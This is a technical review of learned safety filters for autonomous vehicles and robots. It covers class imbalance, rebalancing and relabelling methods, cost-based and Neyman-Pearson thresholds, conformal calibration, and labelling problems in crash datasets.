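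The Texas result fits this account. The severity classes overlapped heavily and Bibb and colleagues used L2 regularisation, and either would help the weights affect the result. For any particular filter, an engineer would need to know whether it classifies all its training examples correctly. But *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) repeats Byrd and Lipton's point that how far regularisation restores the weights' effect depends on settings unrelated to the weights. An engineer who sets a weight of 99 therefore can't be sure of getting its full effect.

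### Relabelling borderline safe examples

*Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares many rebalancing methods on drone data with a far more extreme ratio. The data come from 1,498 simulated flights around obstacles, cut into short windows of position and heading data. A window counts as unsafe if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. Safe windows outnumber unsafe ones 76 to 1 in the training data and 13 to 1 in the test data. The trained network monitors how the drone is flying and doesn't judge proposed actions, but its training data has the same shortage of unsafe examples.

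Their method, U-Balance, relabels some safe windows as unsafe:

1. A small network learns to score how erratic the drone's movement is, from flights that experts have annotated for this.
2. The method converts each safe window's score into z, the number of standard deviations above the average safe window.
3. It relabels the window as unsafe with probability tanh(z − τ), or never if z is below τ.
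4. A second network learns to recognise unsafe windows from the changed labels.

For the drones, τ = 3, so a window with z = 3.5 has a 46% chance of being relabeled. The method relabels about 2% of the training windows, which raises the unsafe share from 1.3% to 3.4%. The test data keep their original labels.

The table compares U-Balance with the same network trained on the original labels and with two standard methods that equalise the classes. The safe accuracies are estimated from the published precision and the 13 to 1 ratio.

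| Training data | Safe accuracy | Unsafe accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 99.4% | 49.8% | 0.939 |
| SMOTE | 96.5% | 58.1% | 0.913 |
| Random undersampling | 94.2% | 59.2% | 0.917 |
| U-Balance | 98.4% | 81.4% | 0.972 |

The network trained on the original labels is less accurate on unsafe actions than on safe ones. Equalising the classes narrows this gap, but it raises unsafe accuracy by less than ten points and slightly worsens the ranking. If class proportions were the whole problem, equal classes should have given roughly equal accuracies. Under the two-curve model, an AUC of 0.917 would allow about 84% accuracy on each class. The problem looks more like a shortage of distinct unsafe examples, which neither interpolation nor discarding safe data can fix. None of the 14 alternatives that Ayotunde and colleagues tested on the drones matched the AUC of the network trained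 without rebalancing.

One of those 14 was class weighting, but the comparison barely tested it. At the setting used, the weighting formula stops counting examples at about 100 per class. The training data have around 800 unsafe windows and many more safe ones, so both classes exceed that limit and receive almost exactly the same weight.

U-Balance raises the AUC, so it does more than move the threshold. Which windows it relabels seems to matter more than the resulting share of unsafe examples. With τ = 0.5 it relabels far more windows and brings the unsafe share to 12.6%, yet unsafe accuracy is lower, at 75.8%. At τ = 3 the relabelled windows have an average closest approach to an obstacle of 1.9 metres, just outside the 1.5-metre limit, compared with 10.9 metres for the other safe windows. The expert annotations agree closely with the safety labels, with a correlation of 0.885, but also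 contain information those labels lack, so U-Balance works partly by adding new data about danger.

The same method also helped on recordings of a real four-legged robot that sometimes got stuck in a forest. The class imbalance there was only 3.2 to 1, and a rule based on the robot's horizontal acceleration replaced expert annotations. Unsafe accuracy rose from 67.4% to 77.6% and the AUC from 0.686 to 0.806. Five of the 14 alternatives also had a higher AUC than the original labels on this robot, so rebalancing can sometimes improve ranking. But the test set has only 22 unsafe windows, so a single decision changes unsafe accuracy by 4.5 points.

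### Adding real accidents

If the problem is too little information about danger, adding new accidents to the training data should help where adding copies of existing ones does not. The best evidence for this in driving comes from world models, which generate video of what the car's camera would see if the car followed a given path. A planner can use a world model to generate the outcome of each candidate path and reject those that end in a collision.

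*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* presents a neutral world model trained on a nearly even mix of ordinary driving and dashcam accident videos. The accident videos provided 6,194 clips of crashes and 1,745 clips of the uneventful driving before them. In a test on 100 other accidents, each model received one camera frame and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. People then checked whether the generated video contained a collision.

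When generation started half a second before impact, the neutral model produced a collision in 86% of the scenes. Two existing models trained on ordinary driving, Vista and GEM, did so in 9% and 12%. In their videos, the car often slowed down or stopped, contrary to the path the models were given, or the gap to the other vehicle didn't close. On 50 uneventful clips from the accident collection, the neutral model generated a false collision in 8% and the other two in 2%. On 100 clips of ordinary driving from another dataset, no model generated a false collision in more than 1%.

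False collisions rise much less than detected ones. In the two-curve model, Vista's figures correspond to curves about 0.7 standard deviations apart, GEM's to about 0.9 and the neutral model's to about 2.5. Moving the threshold doesn't change the distance between the curves, so it could not turn Vista's or GEM's results into the neutral model's. However, the 8% figure rests on four clips, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%.

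The neutral model also chose better between actions. In six trials with a research van, a pedestrian dummy crossed the road ahead, and each model chose between braking and driving on at ten moments per trial. Once the dummy had started to cross, the neutral model chose braking every time and Vista 30% of the time. Before the crossing, Vista correctly chose to drive on every time, while the neutral model braked unnecessarily in 3 of 30 cases, each time at the last moment before the dummy moved. Neither model had trained on data from the van.

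The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the accident videos. The neutral model also has a training loss that emphasises nearby road users, and Vista and GEM differ from it in design. A cleaner test would be to train the same model with and without the accident videos. The neutral model is also far too slow to act as a filter on the road, since it takes about 23 seconds to generate one 25-frame video.

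### Why the gap survived rebalancing

Yang and Sibai tried to correct the imbalance in DeepAccident before they measured the gap. They cut each run into half-second segments of five frames and sorted them into three kinds. Safe segments have safe states and actions, unsafe segments have unsafe states and actions, and transition segments, from just before impact, have safe states but unsafe actions. They repeated every unsafe and transition segment ten times and kept only five safe segments from each run. In a ten-second run that ends in a crash, 19 safe segments and one transition segment become five safe segments and ten copies of the transition segment. If half of all runs ended in a crash, safe and transition segments would be equally common in training.

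The barrier losses also correct for class size. Each part is an average over the examples of one class, so a class with ten times as many examples gets no extra influence. The tenfold repetition is therefore largely redundant in these losses, because repeating every example of a class leaves its average unchanged. The copies can still put unsafe examples into more training batches. They also give accidents more influence on the learned dynamics, whose loss averages over all time steps regardless of label, but they add no new crashes to the training data.

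Repetition may even have made the barrier filters worse at refusing unsafe actions. In the ten-second run above, transition segments rise from one in 20 of the segments with safe states to two in three. The barrier losses use only the safe states from these segments and ignore the unsafe actions, so ten copies of a segment push the barrier value up in the last half-second before a crash. A higher value allows the barrier to fall faster, so the filter accepts more actions there. Yang and Sibai didn't test this, but comparing filters trained with and without the repetition would settle it.

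Class weights may not fix the problem either. These losses use [z]₊, which is exactly zero once an example satisfies its margin. If the network satisfies every margin in the training set, the total loss is zero whatever the class weights are, so the weights can't give one such solution a lower loss than another. They matter at the end of training only if some examples still violate their margins.

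The results of discriminating hyperplanes (DH) are even harder to explain by the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. DH used the same segments, and its loss also averages over each class. If proportions decided the gap, DH should lean the same way as the barrier methods or have no gap. Instead, it refuses most safe actions with the CLIP and VC-1 backbones. A shortage of distinct crashes doesn't predict this reversal either, because in the averaging example such a shortage always makes the filter accept too much.

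Scarcity may still partly explain why none of the three methods ranks actions well. The highest AUC in the experiment is 0.83. Yang and Sibai also found that the dynamics learned from these few accidents gave the action so little influence that the barrier inequality depended almost entirely on the state. But iDBF's AUC was only 0.77 with exact positions and velocities, which should need fewer examples because they describe a scene with far fewer numbers than six camera images. Training the same filter on increasing numbers of distinct crashes would show whether its AUC keeps rising.

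## Second explanation: the wrong error costs and threshold

A filter can rank actions well and still switch from accepting to refusing at the wrong score. A misplaced threshold can be too low or too high, so it can explain why discriminating hyperplanes (DH) refuses most safe actions while iDBF accepts most unsafe ones, a difference that class proportions could not explain.

Yang and Sibai's results are consistent with this explanation. With the VC-1 backbone, DH has an AUC of 0.69, the same as two normal curves 0.70 standard deviations apart. On those curves, a threshold that refuses 91.8% of unsafe actions accepts 24.5% of safe ones, close to the 26.8% that Yang and Sibai measured. For the other three backbones, the same calculation comes within six percentage points of the measured safe accuracy. On the VC-1 curves, a higher threshold would give DH about 64% accuracy on both classes, and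 a lower one would give iDBF about 75%. Changing the thresholds could therefore close both gaps without new data or retraining.

Neither iDBF nor DH sets its threshold according to how bad each kind of error is. iDBF keeps the barrier inequality's default of zero, and DH uses whatever decision boundary training produces.

### The cheapest threshold

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is unsafe. Accepting an unsafe action costs C_miss, refusing a safe one costs C_refusal, and correct decisions cost nothing. On average, accepting the action costs p · C_miss and refusing it costs (1 − p) · C_refusal. Refusing is cheaper when p · C_miss is the larger of the two, which rearranges to

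p > C_refusal / (C_refusal + C_miss).

If the two errors cost the same, the filter should refuse any action that is more likely unsafe than safe. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false refusal, the threshold for refusal drops from a 50% chance of being unsafe to a 1% chance. The filter should then refuse even an action that is 98% likely to be safe, because accepting it costs 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 on average and refusing it costs 0.98.

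Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general rule that also includes the costs of correct decisions. On the road, even a justified refusal makes the car brake. If every refusal costs 1, justified or not, and a miss costs 99, the threshold is 1/99, compared with 1/100 if justified refusals cost nothing. The difference grows as the costs get closer: with a miss cost of 2, the threshold is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Elkan criticises the cost table of a well-known credit dataset for assigning a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

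### Costs and class proportions form one product

The probability p depends on the action's score and on how common unsafe actions are. Let r be the number of safe actions for every unsafe one, and let f_unsafe(s) and f_safe(s) be the heights of the two score curves at score s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the action is unsafe are f_unsafe(s) / f_safe(s) divided by r. The cheapest rule is therefore to refuse when

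f_unsafe(s) / f_safe(s) > r × C_refusal / C_miss.

Costs and proportions appear only in the product on the right. With 99 safe actions per unsafe one and a miss cost of 99, the product is 1, the same as with equal classes and equal costs. In the earlier two-curve example, this miss cost moves the threshold from 3.30 back to 1.00 and raises accuracy on unsafe actions from 9.7% to 84.1%.

Elkan proves that multiplying the number of safe training examples by p*/(1 − p*) makes a learner with a 50% threshold act as if its threshold were p*. For a threshold of 1%, this factor is 1/99. But Elkan recommends training on the original data and changing the threshold afterwards.

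Later evidence mostly supports that advice. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the oversampling method, cites a logistic regression experiment by Goorbergh and colleagues (2022). Oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE improved the balance between the two accuracies only as much as moving the threshold did. They didn't raise the AUC, and they made the models strongly overestimate the risk of the rare class. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), on clinical risk models, also reports that moving the threshold of a well-calibrated model can often match the gains from resampling. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) is a partial exception. In its tests of tree ensembles on five datasets, SMOTE improved the ranking enough to justify slightly worse probability estimates. Networks trained on camera images may behave differently from all these models.

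The rule also depends on the base rate where the filter is used, which can differ greatly from the base rate in training. Elkan's correction multiplies the predicted odds that an action is unsafe by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. Suppose a filter trained on data with 5% unsafe actions gives an action a 50% chance of being unsafe. On a road where one proposed action in 10,000 is unsafe, the corrected chance is 0.19%, and refusing is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 526 times as bad as a false refusal. The correction assumes that only the proportions of safe and unsafe actions have changed, and that each kind looks the same as it did in training.

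*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* turns the product into a slope on a graph of unsafe accuracy against the false refusal rate. All operating points on a line with slope r × C_refusal / C_miss have the same expected cost. This makes it possible to compare Yang and Sibai's VC-1 filters at their published operating points. If 1% of proposed actions are unsafe, the cheapest option depends on the miss cost as follows:

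| Cost of a miss, in false refusals | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 17 | Accept everything |
| 17 to 137 | iDBF |
| 137 to 324 | DH |
| Above 324 | Refuse everything |

Each of the two lopsided filters is the right choice for some range of error costs, but DH has its place in the table only because iDBF's threshold is fixed. Assuming normal curves that match iDBF's AUC, a lower threshold would let iDBF refuse as many unsafe actions as DH does while accepting about 48% of safe ones, compared with DH's 27%.

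### Capping the miss rate instead

Engineers can use Neyman-Pearson classification even if they can't agree on how many needless interventions are as bad as one accepted unsafe action. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) defines it as minimising one error rate while keeping the more serious one at or below a chosen limit α. For a safety filter, this means making as few needless interventions as possible while accepting at most a fraction α of unsafe actions.

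In the two-curve example, a 5% limit on misses puts the threshold at 0.36 and the false refusal rate at 36%. Class proportions don't affect this threshold, because the miss rate is measured only on unsafe actions. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) uses the same pair of curves to compare this kind of threshold, set by the Neyman-Pearson rule, with the error-minimising one. When the less important class is twice as common as the important one, the error-minimising rule gets 25.7% of the important class wrong, up from 15.9% with equal classes, while the Neyman-Pearson rule stays at 5%.

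A limit on misses still implies a miss cost. In the two-curve example, the 5% limit gives the same threshold as a miss cost of 3.6 when safe and unsafe actions are equally common, and as a miss cost of about 360 when safe actions outnumber unsafe ones 99 to 1. An engineer who keeps the limit fixed as unsafe actions become rarer accepts more false refusals for each miss avoided.

A filter that meets the limit on a sample may not meet it in general. Tong and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each and set the threshold on each so that the observed rate of the serious error was at most 5%. About half of the resulting classifiers had a true rate above 5%, and cross-validation did no better. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review, objects that cost-based methods also provide no explicit control over the chance of exceeding a limit.

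Tong and colleagues solve this problem by choosing the threshold from held-out examples of the important class, with a safety margin based on the number of examples. For a driving filter, the most cautious version sets the threshold at the lowest score among n held-out unsafe actions. The filter's true miss rate exceeds a limit α only if all n actions score above the lowest-scoring fraction α of unsafe actions, which happens with probability (1 − α)^n. If the limit is 5%, keeping that probability below 5% requires at least 59 held-out unsafe actions.

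This requirement is hard to meet when events are rare. In one example, Tong and colleagues predict state-led mass killings from 6,365 observations, only 60 of which precede a mass killing. Holding out half of those 60 gives 30 cases, too few to guarantee a miss rate below 7.4% with 90% confidence.

### Training with an explicit miss cost

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions*, revised in 2026, put a miss cost directly into the training of a barrier function. Their method, SafeLink, keeps the tip of a simulated two-link robot arm out of stacked parts and cargo. The training data are 5,792 positions, each labelled safe or unsafe, so the errors concern states instead of actions. A false refusal costs 1, and Hu and colleagues vary the miss cost c:

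| Miss cost c | Misses | False refusals | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 82 | 97.25% |
| 2 | 19 | 157 | 96.96% |
| 5 | 1 | 314 | 94.56% |
| 6.92 | 0 | 387 | 93.32% |
| 10 | 0 | 482 | 91.68% |

The published rates imply about 1,565 unsafe positions and 4,227 safe ones. Raising the cost from 1 to 6.92 therefore raises unsafe accuracy from 95.1% to 100% and lowers safe accuracy from 98.1% to 90.8%. Unsafe accuracy goes from three points below safe accuracy to about nine points above it. Overall accuracy falls throughout the increase in cost.

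In SafeLink, changing the miss cost amounts to moving a threshold. The method fits two functions of position by least squares, S(x) for the unsafe labels and T(x) for the safe ones, and treats a position as unsafe when

(1 + c) · S(x) > 2 · T(x).

The functions S and T don't depend on the cost c. Raising c only changes how large S must be relative to T, so the filter moves to a different point on the same trade-off curve.

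Each further miss avoided adds more false refusals than the one before. Raising c from 1 to 2 removes 58 misses and adds 75 false refusals, while raising it from 5 to 6.92 removes only the last miss and adds 73. If a miss were as bad as 6.92 false refusals, the row with the lowest total error would be c = 2, equivalent to 288 false refusals compared with 387 at c = 6.92. Hu and colleagues chose 6.92 because it is the lowest value of c at which the barrier correctly classifies every unsafe training position.

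All the counts in the table come from those same training positions. The zero misses follow from how Hu and colleagues chose the cost and don't measure how the barrier classifies new positions. Their proof that the barrier covers the whole unsafe region requires every unsafe point to be close to a training position. In the simulation, the arm reached its target without a collision, even though the unsafe region suddenly expanded three times.

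### Adding a margin to the barrier

An engineer can also require the barrier value to exceed a margin η instead of zero, without changing the training. In the braking example, with γ(B) = 2B and a margin of 1 metre, the filter starts rejecting coasting 7.6 metres before the obstacle instead of 6.6.

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* measures the effect on held-out states of a simulated racing car. Its barrier networks learn labels between −1 and 1, and the false-safe rate is the share of unsafe states that the network scores above the margin:

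| Margin η | False-safe rate, obstacles | False-safe rate, track wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70% | 1.81% |
| 0.1 | 0.076% | 0.038% |
| 0.2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The filter uses η = 0.2, the smallest tested margin with no observed errors. This is better evidence than SafeLink's zero errors, because the networks didn't train on these states. But the same states were used to choose the margin, and they can't rule out a small error rate. An observed rate of 0.076% implies at least about 1,300 unsafe states. With no errors among 1,300, the true rate could still be as high as 0.23% at 95% confidence.

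In tests on 200 new track layouts at 4 metres per second, adding the filter to the planner reduced unsafe runs from 12 to 0 but increased stalls from 20 to 31. Successful runs barely changed, from 168 to 169. The experiment doesn't show how many of the extra stalls came from the margin rather than the rest of the filter.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration replaces the trial-and-error choice of a margin with a rule that bounds the miss rate at a chosen level δ:

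1. Set aside n unsafe actions that played no part in training the filter.
2. Score each of them with the finished filter.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Calculate k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋, which is δ(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number.
5. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and refuse every action that scores at least that high.

If a new unsafe action comes from the same source as the n held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses the action only if the action's score is below the k-th lowest held-out score, and the chance of that is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ. The argument doesn't depend on how good the filter is or on the shape of the score curves.

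*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* applies this rule to its moving-ball task with δ = 2%. The calibration set contains one unsafe action from each of 598 episodes, so δ(n + 1) is 11.98 and the threshold is the 11th lowest score. On test data, filters built on three latents missed between 1.8% and 2.1% of unsafe actions.

The rule needs k to be at least 1, which means n ≥ 1/δ − 1. A 2% bound therefore needs at least 49 unsafe examples, and a 0.1% bound needs at least 999. With fewer examples, the filter can keep the guarantee only by refusing every action. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) presents this as a modest requirement and uses the method to tune a driver warning system. The requirement is harder to meet for crashes, because similar frames from one crash don't count as separate examples.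 DeepAccident's validation split has at most 104 crashes, so it could support a bound of about 1% at best. Too few unsafe examples can therefore limit the guarantee even when the filter ranks actions well.

The conformal bound is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. With 49 examples and δ = 2%, the threshold is the single lowest score. About 37% of such calibration sets produce a filter with a true miss rate above 2%, and 8% produce one above 5%. With 598 examples, about 35% still exceed 2%, but only about 3% exceed 3%. Tong and colleagues' method controls the miss rate of the particular filter the engineer ends up with, at the price of about three times as many examples:

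| Limit on the miss rate | Unsafe examples for an average bound | Unsafe examples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Calibrating on safe examples avoids the shortage of unsafe ones, but it limits false alarms to a chosen rate without guaranteeing anything about missed failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses this approach for a two-armed robot, setting the alarm threshold from normal runs.

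### Adjusting the threshold while driving

Huriot and colleagues adjust the threshold during operation, so their guarantee doesn't require future actions to resemble a fixed calibration set. Their filter uses a learned safety value, which estimates how close the car will come to an obstacle if it takes the proposed action and then drives as safely as it can. At every step, the method does the following:

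1. It predicts the safety value of the proposed action.
2. After the car has moved, it uses the new camera image to recompute that value and records by how much the prediction was too optimistic.
3. It sets a margin that covers all but a share α_t of the past overestimates.
4. It accepts the next action only if the predicted value clears the usual threshold by this margin, and otherwise hands control to a learned backup policy.

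The share α_t changes according to

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the latest overestimate was larger than the margin and 0 otherwise. Huriot and colleagues use a target α of 0.2 and a step size λ of 0.05 in one experiment. Each error then lowers α_t by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is an error. If α_t starts at 0.2, the average error rate after T steps is within 17/T of the target, or within 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps.

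In the harder of their two simulations, a car drives towards goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The results are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Filter | Steps with a negative safety value | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

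With α = 0.4, the adaptive filter does better than the fixed one in all three columns. Changing the threshold with the situation can therefore achieve more than choosing a better constant. However, Huriot and colleagues compare the adaptive filter with only one fixed threshold, picked for its balance between safety and task completion. Both kinds of filter sharply reduce the number of goals reached.

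The guarantee applies to the learned safety value, not to actual collisions. The first column of results also relies on that value, so a hazard that the network overlooks counts neither as an error nor as an unsafe step. Because the guarantee is a long-run average, errors can still cluster in the few seconds when they matter most.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, object to methods that judge a safety value by its consistency with later safety values, because the inconsistency can stay small even when the model's predictions are wrong. Their filter compares the model's predicted latent with the one it computes from the next observation, and uses adaptive conformal inference to turn the recent differences into a region of plausible latents. It then acts on the lowest safety value in that region. In simulation and on hardware, the filter significantly reduced failures compared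 with existing latent filters, and the robots still completed their tasks.

### Where a better threshold stops helping

A fixed conformal threshold keeps its guarantee only if future unsafe actions resemble those used for calibration. The filter can break this condition because its interventions change which situations the car reaches. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges that its calibration data have this problem, since they were collected under different switching behaviour from the finished filter's. The moving-ball study calibrates its filter on random actions but uses it to check actions proposed by a planner.

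Even when the condition holds, the bound applies to unsafe actions as a whole, so a filter can meet it and still be weak on one kind of danger. One of the moving-ball filters missed 1.8% of all unsafe actions but 15.3% of those that were unsafe only because of a block in the maze. If such hazards became more common when the filter was in use, the overall miss rate would rise above the bound.

The bound also does not limit false refusals. A filter that scores actions at random can meet a 2% bound by refusing 98% of all actions. In the moving-ball study, a classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and the block refused 5.0% of safe actions at a 20% bound, 25.9% at a 2% bound and 60.0% at a 0.2% bound.

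To miss few unsafe actions, the driving filters would have to refuse an even larger share of safe ones. If we model the scores for safe and unsafe actions as normal curves that match iDBF's AUC with VC-1, a threshold that misses 2% of unsafe actions refuses about 76% of safe ones, slightly more than DH does. Keeping both error rates at 2% would require curves 4.1 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.998, compared with iDBF's 0.83.

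## Third explanation: labels and inputs that do not separate the classes

No threshold gives iDBF a 2% error rate on both safe and unsafe actions, because its scores for the two overlap too much. Some of that overlap may come from the data. If two situations give the filter identical inputs, but the same action is safe in one and unsafe in the other, the filter will misclassify the action in one of them.

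### What weights and thresholds cannot change

Suppose that 40 training examples share the same latent and the same action, and that 30 of them are safe and 10 unsafe. A filter can learn from them only that this combination is unsafe 25% of the time. With a 50% threshold, it accepts all 40. Weighting unsafe examples ten times as heavily raises the learned odds of being unsafe from 1:3 to 10:3, a probability of 77%, so the filter refuses all 40. No weight makes it accept the 30 safe examples and refuse the 10 unsafe ones.

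The same weight also multiplies the odds of every other combination by ten, so the order from least to most risky stays the same. A filter achieves the best trade-off curve its inputs allow if it ranks actions by their true probability of being unsafe given those inputs. More training examples can bring a filter closer to this curve, but only different inputs can raise the curve itself.

Wrong labels can do less damage or more, depending on their pattern. Let p be the true probability that an action is unsafe, a the share of unsafe actions that carry a safe label, and b the share of safe actions that carry an unsafe label. The probability of an unsafe label is then

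p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + p(1 − a − b).

If a and b are the same for all actions and add up to less than 1, this still rises with p, so a filter with enough data would rank actions correctly despite the errors. If the errors depend on the action or the scene, the ranking itself can be wrong, and more data with the same errors won't correct it.

Poor labels and inputs can explain why no threshold gives high accuracy on both classes. They can't explain on their own which class has lower accuracy, because Yang and Sibai's three methods used the same labels and backbones but were not all less accurate on the same class.

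### The labelling rule for DeepAccident

Yang and Sibai label every action from five frames before a crash onward as unsafe and all others as safe, including every action in a run without a crash.

An unsafe action is labeled safe if no crash follows. Suppose a car goes through a red light in two runs. In one it hits a crossing vehicle, and in the other that vehicle arrives a second later and they miss each other. The action is the same, but only the run with the crash has unsafe labels. Such near misses may be common in DeepAccident, because its designers deliberately sent vehicles along crossing paths.

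Yang and Sibai also doubt the five-frame limit, because the car may already be unable to avoid the crash by then, and the action that caused it may have come earlier. The braking example shows how far off the limit can be. A car that coasts towards a stationary obstacle at v metres per second, and can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared, must start braking v/10 seconds before it would hit the obstacle. The table compares this braking time with the five-frame rule for a ten-second run at ten frames per second. The last two columns give the scores of a filter that judges every action correctly.

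| Speed | Latest time to brake | Wrong labels | Safe accuracy | Unsafe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 0.3 s before impact | 2 safe actions labelled unsafe | 100% | 60% |
| 5 m/s | 0.5 s | None | 100% | 100% |
| 10 m/s | 1.0 s | 5 unsafe actions labelled safe | 95% | 100% |
| 15 m/s | 1.5 s | 10 unsafe actions labelled safe | 89% | 100% |

The rule can therefore make a perfect filter appear more accurate on safe actions than on unsafe ones, or the reverse. Real cars can also swerve, and the other vehicle usually moves, so the right limit varies from crash to crash.

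Label errors of this kind are too few to explain the results for discriminating hyperplanes (DH). With the VC-1 backbone, DH refuses 73% of the actions labelled safe, and most of those labels would have to be wrong for the refusals to be correct. Label errors could explain more of the barrier methods' low accuracy on unsafe actions, but only if many of the crashes were slow.

### One action for each scene

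Yang and Sibai also blame their filters' weaknesses on having only one recorded action for each state.

DH's training loss can be zero even if the filter ignores the action. DH accepts an action u in state x if a(x)·u ≥ b(x). Its loss is zero if a(x)·u − b(x) is at least ε for every safe training example and at most −ε for every unsafe one. A network can achieve this with a(x) = 0 everywhere, b(x) = −ε in scenes where the recorded action was safe, and b(x) = ε in scenes where it was unsafe. The filter then accepts every action in the safe scenes and refuses every action, including full braking, in the unsafe ones.

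Nothing shows that DH learned exactly this solution, but the training loss can't rule it out. The test can't either, because its recordings also contain one action per scene. A filter that only recognises dangerous scenes could score well on it and still be unable to identify which actions are safe in a given scene.

### When braking looks dangerous

Qu and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on logged driving can wrongly learn that braking makes a collision more likely. Drivers brake hard when something has already gone wrong, so hard braking and danger occur together in the logs. The DeepAccident labels could have the same effect. If a car brakes too late and still crashes, its braking in the last half-second is labeled unsafe, although it was the best action left.

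Their driving system, SAFER, plans with a world model that predicts the next 1.6 seconds for each candidate sequence of actions. A small network, the risk head, estimates the probability that a collision has happened by each step. Its training gives a collision 20 times the weight of a step without one, but weights don't remove the link between braking and danger. Qu and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

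1. They take a recorded sequence of actions and make a copy with more braking, by lowering every acceleration command by the same random amount between 0.1 and 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1.
2. The world model predicts what follows from both versions, starting from the same situation.
3. The risk head estimates the collision probability for each version.
4. If the estimate is higher for the version with more braking, the difference is added to the loss.

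If the risk head predicts a 30% chance of a collision for the recorded actions and 45% for the copy with harder braking, the penalty is 0.15. If it predicts 20% for the copy, the penalty is zero. The method needs no record of what would have happened if the driver had braked harder. Qu and colleagues also prevent the penalty from changing the world model, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the recorded driving look more dangerous.

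The penalty is based on the assumption that braking harder never increases the risk, which is wrong when another car follows closely. Qu and colleagues leave the penalty out when they adapt SAFER online in the MetaDrive simulator. The other cars there replay recorded movements and don't react, so they can hit a car that slows down.

SAFER's training data also contain direct evidence that braking helps. Qu and colleagues collected the data by letting partly trained agents drive in CARLA and adding scripted mistakes, such as keeping the throttle on when an expert driving policy would brake. In states where the expert brakes for a hazard, collisions within the next 1.6 seconds were about half as common when the car braked as when it didn't. Ordinary logs rarely allow such a comparison of different actions in the same kind of situation.

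Adding the risk estimate to SAFER's planner reduced pedestrian collisions from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 kilometres and raised the share of routes completed without a collision from 38% to 50%. These figures measure the effect of the whole risk head. Qu and colleagues don't report a version without the braking penalty, so the penalty's own contribution is unknown.

The risk head did much better on recorded collisions than on collisions in SAFER's own driving. From one second before impact, it assigned a collision probability above 50% to at least 95% of recorded collisions, and it never assigned more than 29% in 4,500 decisions from collision-free driving. These recordings came from its training data. When the final system drove, only 4% of vehicle collisions and 5% of pedestrian collisions had a predicted probability of 50% or more at any point in the last 1.6 seconds.

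One likely reason is that the planner avoids actions that the risk head rates as dangerous, so the collisions that remain are mostly those the risk head failed to predict. The risk head still ranked these situations well, with an AUC of 0.89 two seconds before impact and 0.95 just before it. A lower threshold would help only in part. The estimated risk never reached 4% for a collision-free decision, so a 4% threshold would have caused no false alarms. But the median estimate before a collision stayed below 2%, so at any given moment the filter would have missed more than half of the collisions.

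### Leaving uncertain moments unlabelled

Instead of guessing when a crash became unavoidable, researchers can leave the states before it unlabelled at first. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) labels the collision itself as unsafe and the states in successful runs as safe. It leaves the nine time steps before each collision unlabelled, which is 1.8 seconds in the simulations and 1.35 seconds on the robot.

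Training begins with the labelled states. Later, the method labels the uncertain ones as follows:

1. A network proposes the safest action it can find in the uncertain state.
2. The known dynamics of the robot give the next state.
3. The uncertain state counts as safe if the barrier rates the next state as safe and that state resembles the training data. Otherwise it counts as unsafe.

The resemblance check uses two classifiers with different thresholds. If their outputs differ for a state, the method treats that state as unfamiliar. Without this check, the barrier could label a state as safe by extrapolating into a region with no training data. In the simulations, training took noticeably longer when Yu and colleagues removed the check.

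Yu and colleagues also criticise the standard barrier loss, which iDBF and SABLAS use. A barrier function requires only that at least one action in each state satisfy the inequality, but the loss pushes every recorded safe action to satisfy it. If several drivers with different habits produced the data, the barrier has to fit the actions of all of them. Yu and colleagues apply the condition only to the safest action their network finds. This could make a filter reject more safe actions, because the part of the loss they replace is the one that directly rewards accepting recorded safe actions.

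For a test on a real robot, Yu and colleagues drove it by hand around pedestrians for 40 minutes, 25 of which contained failed runs. Their method succeeded in 28 of 30 trials (93.3%) and a standard learned barrier in 14 (46.7%). The best conventional navigation system succeeded in 26, which is too close to 28 to show a difference. The robot moved at no more than 0.22 metres per second, and its input was 11 numbers describing its own motion and the pedestrians' recent positions. The trials don't separate the effect of the new labels from that of the changed loss, and Yu and colleagues don't report safe and unsafe accuracy.

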